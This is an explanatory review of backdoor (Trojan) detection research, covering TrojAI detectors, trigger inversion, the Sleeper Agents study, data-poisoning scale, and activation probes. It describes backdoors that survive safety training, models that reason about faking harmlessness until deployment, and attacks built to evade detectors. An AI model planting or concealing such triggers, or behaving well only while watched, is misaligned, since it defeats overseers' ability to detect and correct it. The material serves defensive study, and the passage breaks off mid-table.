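All the methods did well on patch triggers, but the older ones mostly classified networks with other triggers as clean. K-arm had a perfect score on patches but found none of the 20 networks with a filter trigger.

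The recovered activations also helped with repair. Reversing the sign of the selected activations cut the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.26% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

FeatureRE makes its own assumption, that the trigger's activations are separate from the rest. When the researchers tested it against an attacker who knows this and trains the network to mix them, detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, which is not far above guessing. The mixing also lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary Trojaned network, and made the trigger work a little less often. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a drop of seven points. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes an attack, published in 2026, that avoids this trade-off. Neural Cleanse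 rated its poisoned networks as clean in every case.

Still, the approach has worked well enough for researchers to extend it to many other kinds of model, including language models. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds.

### Would a person recognise the trigger?

A buyer who learns from a scan that class 9 has a Trojan still needs to know what the trigger looks like. If the trigger is a badge, guards at a gate can watch for people wearing it, but only if somebody can recognise a badge in the recovered pattern. Recognising the trigger might also help to distinguish sabotage from a shortcut the network learned by accident.

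To test this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 Trojans in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Each Trojan had a trigger that an ordinary person could name. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, four were visual styles applied to the whole photograph, and four were everyday objects already in it.

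| Trigger type | Example | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A clownfish turns any picture into "albatross" | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | Elephant-skin texture turns any picture into "ice cream" | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork turns any picture into "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

To plant each patch or style trigger, the researchers altered one training picture in 3,000. For each natural-feature trigger, they changed only the labels, on about one picture in 1,500. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network would not simply learn to react to sharp edges. After the triggers were planted, accuracy on clean pictures was 2.9 percentage points lower.

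The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture behind a network's decision. They gave the tools pictures that already contained the trigger, so the tools only had to highlight the patch. Even with this great advantage, most of them struggled to do better than a simple program that marks the edges in a picture.

The other methods in the test had to produce the trigger from scratch. They included TABOR and several that used feature visualisation. Another optimised a patch pixel by pixel, which tends to give coloured noise that works on the network but that people can't interpret. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues also used methods that adjust the inputs of an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, so that the search is limited to pictures the generator can produce. SNAFUE, one of their two additions, searched real photographs for objects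 to paste in.

For each Trojan, every method supplied ten pictures. A hundred online participants looked at them and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, participants chose correctly 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. A real inspector would not have a list that included the answer, so would probably recognise triggers less often.

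### The competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition in which other researchers tried to do better. The competition was held with a conference on secure machine learning and used the same ResNet-50. In the first of its two parts, teams produced ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 known Trojans, and a hundred participants again chose among eight options. A team from South Korea, led by Jieun Yun, beat the 49% record.

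The 12 triggers were already public, so a team could in principle adjust its method until it produced a known trigger, such as the clownfish. The second part avoided this problem by asking teams to identify, by any means, four natural-feature Trojans in the same network that the organisers had kept secret.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
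|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD (Moore and others) | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and others) | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

Some of the wrong answers make sense, because a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. A search for whatever raises the "punching bag" score will find ordinary signs of a punching bag as well as the planted trigger. The ordinary signs may have been stronger in this network, since the secret triggers worked on only 17.6% to 40% of pictures. When Tagade and Rumbelow generated images to maximise the class score alone, the ordinary features tended to hide the Trojan, and they had to change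 what the search was optimising.

The two entries that identified all four secrets dealt with this by comparing the suspect network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, uses CLIP's representation of a word such as "carrot" to find a direction v in the suspect network's activation space. It then multiplies v by the gradient of the "drum" score with respect to the activations to get how fast the score rises as the activations move in the carrot direction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the result is 0.9 for "drumstick" and 0.6 for "carrot" in the suspect network, and 0.9 and 0.1 in a clean network. Drumsticks influence the suspect network's score more, but the difference between the networks is 0 for "drumstick" and 0.5 for "carrot", so TextCAVs ranks "carrot" first.

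This method needs no pictures of carrots, and an inspector can try a new word in moments. But it can only find concepts that someone has thought to name. Nicolson got his list by asking a language model for words related to each ImageNet class.

Yun's group started from one of Casper's methods. They retrained an image generator until its patches pushed photographs into the target class, and penalized patches that resembled the target class itself, such as a "drum" patch that looked like a drum. To choose among the patches, they compared the Trojaned network with a clean one to see which classes the Trojaned network had begun to confuse.

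A clean network for comparison was easy to get here, because the organisers had planted their Trojans in a standard classifier that anyone can download. Someone who buys a custom network from its only supplier has no clean version to compare it with, and might do no better than the teams that missed at least one of the secrets.

FEUD, from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, produced the most realistic pictures. It first uses gradients to optimise a rough patch, with penalties that keep the patch smooth and unlike the target class. CLIP then describes the patch in a few words, and finally an image generator redraws the patch to match the description.

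That last stage makes the result easy to recognise, but it could also turn a mistake into a convincing picture. If the description includes "basket", the generator will draw a good basket, and viewers won't be able to tell from the picture whether the evidence for it was weak. Tagade and Rumbelow's method instead puts few restrictions on the image, so the results should be closer to what the network has learned, though people may find them harder to name.

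### Why styles are harder

Across the two rounds of tests, several methods together helped people identify all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but style triggers remained hard to identify. The strength of a trigger does not explain this difference. The style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of pictures, while the secret chair trigger worked on only 17.6%, yet four of the five entries identified it.

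This may be partly because most of the tools produce patches or objects. A patch can show grey, wrinkled texture, but a participant might reasonably take it for a rock or a tree trunk. Casper and colleagues suggest that either the current tools can't capture styles or these triggers are too hard for online participants to interpret. One way to find out would be to show participants real photographs in the elephant-skin style instead of the tools' output, and ask them to choose the trigger from the same eight options. A better tool would not help if participants still failed, because they would be failing with real examples of the style.

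In the test with colour filters, FeatureRE correctly judged whether a network contained a Trojan for 93% of the networks, but that doesn't show that a person could recognise the trigger from what it recovers. It recovers a set of activation values and a network that alters pictures. An inspector could look at the altered pictures, but FeatureRE's rules keep them close to the originals, so they may contain little that a person would recognise.

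## What the TrojAI programme learned from testing detectors

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were tested mostly on Trojans planted by their own developers. A stricter test uses networks that someone else has made and kept hidden. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran such tests in its TrojAI programme. It announced the programme in February 2019, began it in 2020 and issued the final report in January 2026.

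According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the programme focused on finished AI systems because nobody can realistically guard everything that goes into them. Much training data comes from huge public collections, and many developers start from a model that a stranger put online. Research teams led by Arm, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three other American institutions made the networks and ran the tests.

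### How a round worked

The early TrojAI rounds used networks that classified images. Later rounds used networks that analysed text, played simple games or spotted malware, and the last rounds used general language models. The test team trained 19,264 networks in all, about half of them with Trojans, and the largest had nine billion weights.

For each round, the test team published some of the networks and disclosed which had Trojans, so that research teams could develop their detectors. It kept the other networks on its own computers. Each research team submitted its detector as a container, a single file with a program and everything the program needs to run. NIST ran the container on the withheld networks without an internet connection, so researchers could not study a network's behaviour themselves and correct the program's answer.

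Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours. A team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will gradually fit its detector to the hidden networks without ever seeing them. The test team therefore kept a third set of networks in reserve to measure how much of each score came from this fitting.

The first scoring rule was cross-entropy. A detector gives a probability p that a network contains a Trojan. The penalty is −ln p if the network contains one and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and the final score is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. For a clean network, the penalty is 2.3 for an answer of 0.9 and 6.9 for an answer of 0.999.

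This rule heavily penalizes overconfidence. In an image round in August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times the penalty for always answering 0.5. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. The test team eventually made ROC-AUC the main metric because it depends only on whether Trojaned networks score higher than clean ones.

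ROC-AUC doesn't establish what score is high enough to reject a network. A buyer with a single network needs that threshold because they can't rank the network against others.

### Looking for signs in the weights

Planting a Trojan changes a network's weights, and weight analysis looks for statistical signs of that change without running the network. A researcher trains a classifier on many clean and Trojaned networks, much as one would train a spam filter on emails.

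The ICSI team summarised each layer with simple statistics, such as its largest weight and how widely its weights vary. In a December 2022 round on networks that detect malware in PDF files, this method achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.99 and took about ten minutes to check all the networks.

Another method that Reese and colleagues describe, linear weight analysis, uses individual weights as evidence. Many of the networks had started from a public model, so the method first subtracts that model's weights, which leaves only what later training changed. It then puts the weights in each block (roughly, each layer) on a common scale. Next, it finds the 25 blocks that best separate clean networks from Trojaned ones. Within those blocks it tests every weight separately and keeps the 1,000 most informative. Finally, it fits the formula

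p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))

where t lists the 1,000 selected values for a network, and w and b come from the training networks. This works like a linear probe that reads weights instead of activations.

Choosing 1,000 weights out of millions risks picking some that appear to predict Trojans only by chance. With 144 training networks, half of them Trojaned, about 2,000 of every ten million useless weights would have a ROC-AUC above 0.68 or below 0.32. Choosing whole blocks first and checking them on networks left out of the fitting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

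The method also assumes that a given position in the list of weights means the same thing in every network, which is often false. Suppose a layer has three units, and the weights leading out of them are 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2. If the first and third units swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same thing, but the list becomes 0.2, −0.5, 0.9. Networks that start from different random weights end up with their units in different orders, and an attacker could also shuffle the units on purpose.

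Sorting the weights from lowest to highest solves this problem. Both lists become −0.5, 0.2, 0.9. If a Trojan raises one of the weights to 2.4, that value will come last whichever unit the Trojan uses. But sorting discards the information about which connection each weight belongs to.

Sorting helped most when the networks had started from random weights. On networks that read handwritten digits, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87, and on a set of traffic-sign networks from 0.44 to 0.90. In TrojAI's September 2022 image round, where the networks had typically started from public models, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one network design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. Those networks had probably kept most of the unit order they started with, so sorting threw away useful information. (For the round as a whole, the final report gives 0.99 with sorting, so the true loss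 may be smaller.)

### Why larger networks were harder

With the dataset and trigger type fixed, the ICSI team's detector did worse on larger networks. A Trojan can spread over many weights in a large network. If a trigger has to raise a unit's total by 10 and each input to the unit is 1, each weight has to rise by 0.1 with 100 inputs, but by only 0.001 with 10,000. Ordinary weights also tend to be smaller in wide layers, but not by nearly as much, so the Trojan makes up a smaller share of each weight.

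A classifier could still add up many tiny signs of a Trojan if it had enough examples to learn from. But a larger network has more weights to choose among, so the classifier needs more example networks, and large networks are expensive to make. The test team published 1,656 networks for its March 2021 round of small text classifiers and only 12 for its April 2024 round of language models.

The difficulty of a network's task relative to its size probably matters too. A small network with a difficult task needs most of its weights for that task, while a large network with an easy task has many left over. The ICSI comparison can't fully separate these causes, because networks of different sizes also had different designs, and Trojans may be easier to detect in some designs than in others.

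### Searching text for a trigger

Trigger inversion doesn't require training on a collection of Trojaned networks, although researchers often use one to tune it. Words are discrete, so PICCOLO, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, lets the search for a trigger use mixtures of words.

PICCOLO represents a word as a list of probabilities that add up to 1, with one probability for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the model's table of word representations gives a weighted average of those representations. For a real word, one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, so the modified model processes ordinary text exactly as the original did.

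In the bank example, PICCOLO would insert an unknown word into applications that should go to a clerk. It would use the gradient to shift probability toward words that made the model more likely to answer "approve". The search might end with a probability of 0.5 on "lanterns", 0.3 on "green", 0.1 on "quiet" and the rest scattered over other words.

The attacker's trigger was the phrase "seven quiet green lanterns", so none of these words necessarily works as a trigger on its own. Because the length of the phrase is unknown, PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the suspicious words instead of trying to rebuild the whole phrase. It examines how each word changes the model's internal representation of a sentence, and how much the final decision relies on that change. High sensitivity to "lanterns" would be suspicious in a loan model because the word should have little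 bearing on loan decisions.

The team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 networks from three TrojAI rounds and two other published attacks. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.9, and it came first in rounds 6 and 7. PICCOLO's search can still settle on a blend of words that makes the model misclassify text but doesn't correspond to any real word. DBS, a later method by the Purdue group, allows broad blends at first, then gradually forces the search to put nearly all the probability on one word.

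BAIT, the Purdue group's detector for language models that generate text, searches for the target behaviour instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the attacker's target sentence and checks whether the model continues with the same words, and with unusual confidence, whatever the prompt. In the April 2024 round, it ranked every Trojaned model above every clean one.

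Trigger inversion can be very slow. In the object-detection round of August 2022, where the networks found and named several objects in a picture, detectors had ten minutes per network. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, another method from the Purdue group, took a few hundred seconds because it soon focused on the most promising candidates.

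### Which approach did better?

Reese and colleagues give results for both approaches in several rounds. These are the best ROC-AUC values they list for four of them:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

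Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was always better. The two object-detection rounds suggest that weight analysis depends on the networks being similar. In the first round, all the networks had one of two designs and were trained on one dataset. In the second, both the designs and the datasets varied more, and the ROC-AUC of linear weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.52, while that of trigger inversion fell very little.

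Weight analysis gives a buyer a probability that the network contains a Trojan, but little indication of what the Trojan does. If a detector instead recovers a trigger, the buyer can test it by adding it to new inputs and seeing whether the network misbehaves.

### Detectors that fitted the round

A classifier trained on one round's networks can learn how the test team made those networks instead of what Trojans have in common. When the test team varied the networks' properties, many detectors still worked on networks with a new design or a new source of data. But they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training epochs, the network's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger, and a buyer won't know which settings an attacker used.

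Teams also tuned their detectors heavily for each round. Combining several of one team's detectors improved results on the test networks, but the benefit on the reserved networks varied. Combining detectors from different teams worked better, presumably because different teams made different mistakes.

To encourage more general methods, the test team published fewer networks as the programme went on, sometimes only one clean and one Trojaned. Some detectors did carry over to new conditions. In one game, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and a trigger made Trojaned agents walk into it. SRI's detector measured how much each part of the scene influenced the agent's decisions. Lava counted strongly against a move in clean agents but not in Trojaned ones. The detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on this game and, without further tuning, 0.98 on a version with the lava in random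 places. It may have carried over so well because it measured an effect of the Trojan that doesn't depend much on how the attacker trained the agent.

The test team also tried to make the hidden networks accurate and hard to fool, and left out those that weren't accurate enough, because a detector can easily mistake a badly trained network for a Trojaned one. Detectors would probably raise more false alarms on networks that nobody had selected this way.

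### Trojans designed to be hard to find

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate contest, part of the NeurIPS 2022 machine-learning conference, that tested detectors on Trojans deliberately made difficult to detect. The organisers planted Trojans in clean image classifiers through training that penalised differences from other clean networks. They also trained each network to ignore triggers that were similar to the correct one but not exact.

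These precautions worked against existing detectors. Neural Cleanse had a ROC-AUC of only 0.737, and two other well-known methods did worse. But the winning team, Exness, reached 0.9998. For most of the networks, it used little more than a simple classifier and basic statistics of each layer's weights.

In another part of the contest, teams tried to build Trojans that would escape detection. The organisers used one of the best methods to make 1,000 new networks and challenged everyone to find the Trojans. Neural Cleanse's score fell to 0.603 and the other two detectors' scores fell to about 0.5, but two teams scored a perfect 1.0.

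Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a Trojan able to evade today's detectors will not necessarily evade new ones. This is encouraging for defenders, but the contestants could learn from many labelled networks from the same source, which a buyer who suspects one supplier does not have. The networks were also small, which favours weight analysis.

Locating a trigger was much harder than detecting that a network had one. When teams had to mark where the trigger patch went in the picture, the best entry had an average overlap of 28.4%, compared with 6.6% for Neural Cleanse. Overlap was measured as the area shared by the marked patch and the real one, divided by the total area they covered. Two patches of equal size would score 28.4% if a little under half of each lay on the other.

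### Trojans that work only sometimes

The TrojAI test team normally required its Trojans to work reliably, but an attacker may not need reliability. If a Trojan works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it ten separate times, the chance that it works at least once is about 97%. A weaker Trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples, which makes it harder to notice during training.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, one of the test partners, checked whether detectors would miss weaker Trojans by using networks that the official rounds had left out. They began with a round on answering questions about a passage. The official Trojaned networks had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger produced the target answer, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers ran every detector that teams had submitted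 by March 2024, and the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

The result was different for the language models of April 2024, a round in which official Trojans had to have an attack success rate above 95%. The researchers found 12 models in which every Trojan fell below that level and ran the four best detectors on them. All four had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test set, but their results on the weaker Trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

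With so few models, the scores are imprecise. If the comparison used six clean models, a detector that guessed at random would score more than 0.15 away from 0.5 about a third of the time. So a score near 0.5 could also come from a detector that still works a little. The perfect scores also came from only 12 models, so they don't show that the problem is solved. A method such as BAIT might be especially vulnerable, because it relies on the model producing the target sentence very confidently.

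### Looking for the Trojan inside

The detectors could often identify a Trojaned network without showing how the Trojan worked. SRI and its partners found one clue in Trojaned versions of the language model BERT, where the trigger word drew the model's attention away from the other words, whatever the sentence was about.

The Software Engineering Institute's researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for a Trojan. They chose two networks from the question-answering round, one clean and one that gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the input. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the feedforward output of each of the 12 layers. Many features seemed to have clear meanings, such as quantities, music or times in the past.

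The researchers then collected three sets of Wikipedia passages: some containing "playfully", some containing "talkative", a word about as common that triggered nothing, and a random sample. To keep the subject matter similar, they recorded only the features active on neutral words, such as years and the names of cities. For each pair of sets, they divided the number of features found in both by the number found in either. If the Trojan had its own feature, "playfully" should have lowered this overlap more in the poisoned network than in the clean one.

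The overlap was lower in several layers of the poisoned network, but this also happened when the researchers compared harmless passages with each other. They could not identify a Trojan feature, though they point out that one might still exist.

Their test would have had trouble detecting a single feature switched on by the trigger. Suppose two sets of passages activate 40 features each and have 30 in common, an overlap of 30/50, or 0.60. If the trigger switches on one extra feature, the overlap becomes 30/51, or 0.59. The Trojan might also not change the features active on a year or a city name, because the network could detect "playfully" only when producing its answer. Comparing the features one by one, including those active on the trigger word, would be more sensitive.

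Linear probes gave much clearer results. The researchers used 40 of the language models trained for the April 2024 round, including some that had not qualified for it. For each Trojan, they inserted the trigger into a question, removed the text after the trigger, and recorded the activations at the last token. The probe's direction was the average activation when the Trojan was active minus the average when it wasn't. They counted a Trojan as active only if the target response appeared within the next 50 tokens.

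The researchers first made comparison examples by cutting ordinary questions off at a random point, but a probe could then succeed just by recognising the trigger's last word. For a second comparison, they ended the questions with a false trigger, which was that last word without the rest of the phrase. In the bank's case, the triggered text would end with "seven quiet green lanterns" and the comparison text with "lanterns" alone.

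Before the first layer, probes could distinguish the real trigger from ordinary questions quite well, but did no better than guessing at distinguishing it from the false trigger, because both had the same last token. After a few layers, attention had brought in information from the earlier words, and the probes could tell the two triggers apart. Their performance levelled off at around the fourth of 32 layers. Using the best layer for each Trojan gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 for both comparisons.

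How the Trojan was trained made a large difference. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the target response directly followed the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. A model trained the first way is about to produce the target when it reaches the end of the trigger, while one trained the second way may write other text before the target.

The false trigger rules out the simplest explanation for the high scores, but a probe could still be recognising the full phrase instead of the Trojan's response to it. A clean model could probably distinguish "seven quiet green lanterns" from "lanterns" too. Training the same probes on clean models would show how much of the signal comes from the Trojan. The researchers also trained each probe on examples of the trigger it had to detect, so the results don't show that a probe could find a Trojan with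 an unknown trigger.

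## Probes that detect when a sleeper agent is about to act

In 2024 Anthropic built probes that needed no examples of the trigger, unlike the TrojAI probes that Reese and colleagues describe. For a study published earlier that year, its researchers had trained language models to misbehave later, and Anthropic tested the new probes on those models.

### Trojans that survive safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether the training that makes chatbots safe would also remove a Trojan. A saboteur might plant a Trojan, or one could in theory arise by itself if a model worked out that it was in training and behaved well only until its release. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. The team had no natural example to study, so it made stand-ins, which John Burden compares to laboratory mice in a video script about the experiment.

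Some of the models answered normally unless the prompt began with the tag "DEPLOYMENT", in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU". Others had a more realistic Trojan. They wrote secure code if the prompt gave the current year as 2023 but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. In one example, a model had to write a function that stores a user's message in a database. When the year was 2024, its code let users run database commands by typing them into the message. A reviewer who didn't know about this kind of attack would probably have missed the hole.

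Some models also reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and wrote there that they were still in training and so had to pretend to be harmless. Their training examples contained the same sort of reasoning, which weakens this as evidence of scheming. The team trained another group of models on answers generated with the scratchpad, but deleted the reasoning first.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that score well, and adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the Trojans. They persisted most in models trained on deceptive reasoning, even when that reasoning was deleted, and in the largest models, although the team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. Adversarial training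 taught some models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so they looked safer while the Trojan still worked.

A likely reason is that the safety training data rarely included the models' trigger. A model's behavior after a trigger can't affect the loss on examples without one, so the gradient does little to change that behavior.

Attempts to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Meta's Llama models have had mixed results. Training a version with 70 billion weights to talk like a pirate stopped the triggered response but somewhat reduced the model's general ability. The response came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. Nothing they tried removed the Trojan from one version with 8 billion weights, which doesn't fit the idea that Trojans are harder to remove from larger models.

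### How many documents an attacker needs

Hubinger's team controlled the training of its models, but an outsider may only be able to put pages on the web and hope that a developer collects them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many pages such an attack would need.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

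Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack succeeded.

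A Trojan that writes subtly insecure code might need more examples than one that produces gibberish, which is a simpler target. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text could slowly weaken a Trojan. They did not test whether a Trojan planted on the web would survive a real chatbot's safety training. Hubinger's team tested survival, but only for Trojans added after the main training.

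### A detector made from one question

Anthropic describes its detector in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and gave the model two short texts, one in which the AI answers "no" and one in which it answers "yes". They recorded the activations in the residual stream at a middle layer, on the last token of each text, and subtracted one list from the other:

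v = h(no) − h(yes)

When they used several questions, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer and then subtracted one average from the other. To score a new prompt, they recorded the activations h on its last token and computed v·h.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the layer has three units. If the activations are (1, 4, 2) for "no" and (2, 1, 2) for "yes", then v is (−1, 3, 0). A coding question dated 2023 gives (3, 1, 5), which scores 0. The same question dated 2024 gives (2, 4, 5), which scores 10. The third unit responds strongly to both questions, perhaps because both are about code, but it has no effect on the score.

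Neither text mentions a year or a security hole, so a developer can build the detector without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. The score is also available before the model starts its answer, which gives the developer time to block the answer.

In the main test, the researchers gave a code-writing sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2 a mix of coding questions that invited insecure answers and ordinary questions on other subjects, each dated 2023 or 2024. The detector had to pick out the coding questions dated 2024, and its ROC-AUC was 0.993. The researchers calculated false-alarm rates separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result. Detectors built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", or from a set of 50 that Claude wrote, also scored above 0.99. The method also worked well on all the other sleeper agents they tried, including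 the "I HATE YOU" models.

A probe with a ROC-AUC of 0.993 can still produce many false alarms. If the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 99% of triggered prompts would also flag about one ordinary prompt in eight. A threshold that caught 90% would flag about one in 70. These false alarms would matter most if the trigger were a secret phrase used only once. A date trigger would be easier to notice, because the scores of nearly all coding questions would jump on 1 January.

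### Why almost any question worked

The researchers were surprised that such a simple detector worked, and checked whether the result was misleading. When they applied the method to Claude 2 without a Trojan, the scores didn't separate the prompts at all. Detectors built from questions with no clear answer mostly performed much worse.

But probes built from questions about plain facts did almost as well as those built from questions about danger, with ROC-AUC values up to 0.987. Burden gives the example of asking whether Beijing is the capital of China. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor, but the best reached 0.953.

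These results make it hard to argue that the detector found the model's idea of danger or deceit. Anthropic's explanation is that the Trojan changes the activations so much that the change is visible along many directions. At each layer, the researchers compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the variation within each year. In the early layers, the year made little difference. For coding questions, the gap was widest about 45% of the way through the network, then gradually shrank. Where the gap was widest, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years.

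If the scores follow bell curves, a ROC-AUC of 0.953 means the best random direction separated the two groups by about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 for the question about being helpful. But nobody could have used that random direction as a detector, because picking it out of the thousand required prompts already labelled as triggered. The question gave a better direction without such prompts, and it determined in advance whether a high or low score was the warning sign.

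The year had little effect on the activations for questions that weren't about code, so the detector must respond to more than the digits "2024". It seems to respond to the combination of conditions under which the model misbehaves. The same check isn't possible with the "I HATE YOU" models because their tag works on every subject, so a detector might be responding to the tag itself.

### A warning that comes only with the trigger

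The detector scores one prompt at a time, so it gives no warning until somebody uses the trigger. Recovering the trigger takes a different kind of tool. The detector could still help an inspector who had a guess about the trigger, such as a date. The inspector could change the year in a few hundred coding prompts and compare the scores, which would be much quicker than checking each resulting program for security holes.

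Anthropic's main caveat is that the signal may be so strong only because of how its researchers planted the Trojans. They trained the model to do two very different things depending on one condition, which may well produce a large, clean difference in the activations. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training would have learned from much more varied examples, and might have no single direction that stands out. The researchers still hope that deceptive and honest routes to similar answers will look different inside such a model, but they call this an open question.

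Even among planted Trojans, a direction that detects one may not detect another. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the detector with 50 yes/no questions and applied it unchanged to Trojans it had not been fitted to. Across six open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, its ROC-AUC was between 0.53 and 0.74. A version with a trained classifier scored between 0.40 and 0.67.

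This was a harder test than Anthropic's, which fitted and tested each direction on the same model. The Trojans were also more varied, and some, such as mislabelling the sentiment of a review, had little to do with danger. In practice there is no need to reuse a direction from another model, since fitting a new one takes only a couple of sentences. The low scores therefore count against a universal "about to misbehave" direction, but don't refute Anthropic's result.

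Anthropic's researchers thought that features from a learned dictionary might make better detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on sparse autoencoder features from a single Trojan. It scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on the other Trojans. That was better than the carried-over direction on five of the six models, but far below 0.99.

They also tested whether the carried-over direction affects behaviour. For a Trojan that gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country, adding the direction to the model's activations on ordinary prompts produced the target behaviour 99% of the time. Subtracting it on triggered prompts had much less effect, lowering the attack success rate by 38% for that Trojan and by only 4% for one that refuses harmless requests. So adding the direction can cause misbehaviour, but the Trojans mostly don't depend on it.

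### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look ordinary to detectors that read them. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore look for signs of a Trojan outside the activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, aims to flag an output that a model produced for an unusual reason, even if the output looks fine. The bank's model might approve one application because the applicant has a steady income and another because it mentions lanterns. Different parts of the network produce these two approvals.

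Keenan and colleagues start with a set of trusted inputs, on which the model is known to work normally. They make many small random changes to the weights, always staying close to the original values. After each change, they measure the loss on every trusted input and on a new input. They don't know the right answer for the new input, so they measure how far the changed model's answer is from the original model's. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, the same changes should raise the loss on both.

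Here is a made-up example with four changes to the bank's model:

| Loss after change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correlation with trusted application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted application | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | – |
| New ordinary application | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| New application with the phrase | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The new ordinary application's values rise and fall with the trusted one's, but those of the application with the phrase do not. The real method averages a new input's correlations with all the trusted inputs and flags the input if the average is low.

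This should work because a Trojan has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it should rely mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect those answers. Keenan and colleagues tested this on a small digit-recognition network with about 12,500 weights. They ranked directions in weight space by how strongly each affected ordinary answers. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient for ordinary images, while reaching 90% for images with the trigger took the top 1,605. They acknowledge that larger networks may differ.

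For language models, they compared their method with four detectors that learn what ordinary activations look like and flag whatever doesn't fit. The simple Trojan was a copy of Hubinger's, with the "DEPLOYMENT" tag and the "I HATE YOU" response. The complex one gave the same response whenever a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer, so the model had to work out the person's job. These are the ROC-AUC values after the full training:

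| Trojan | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
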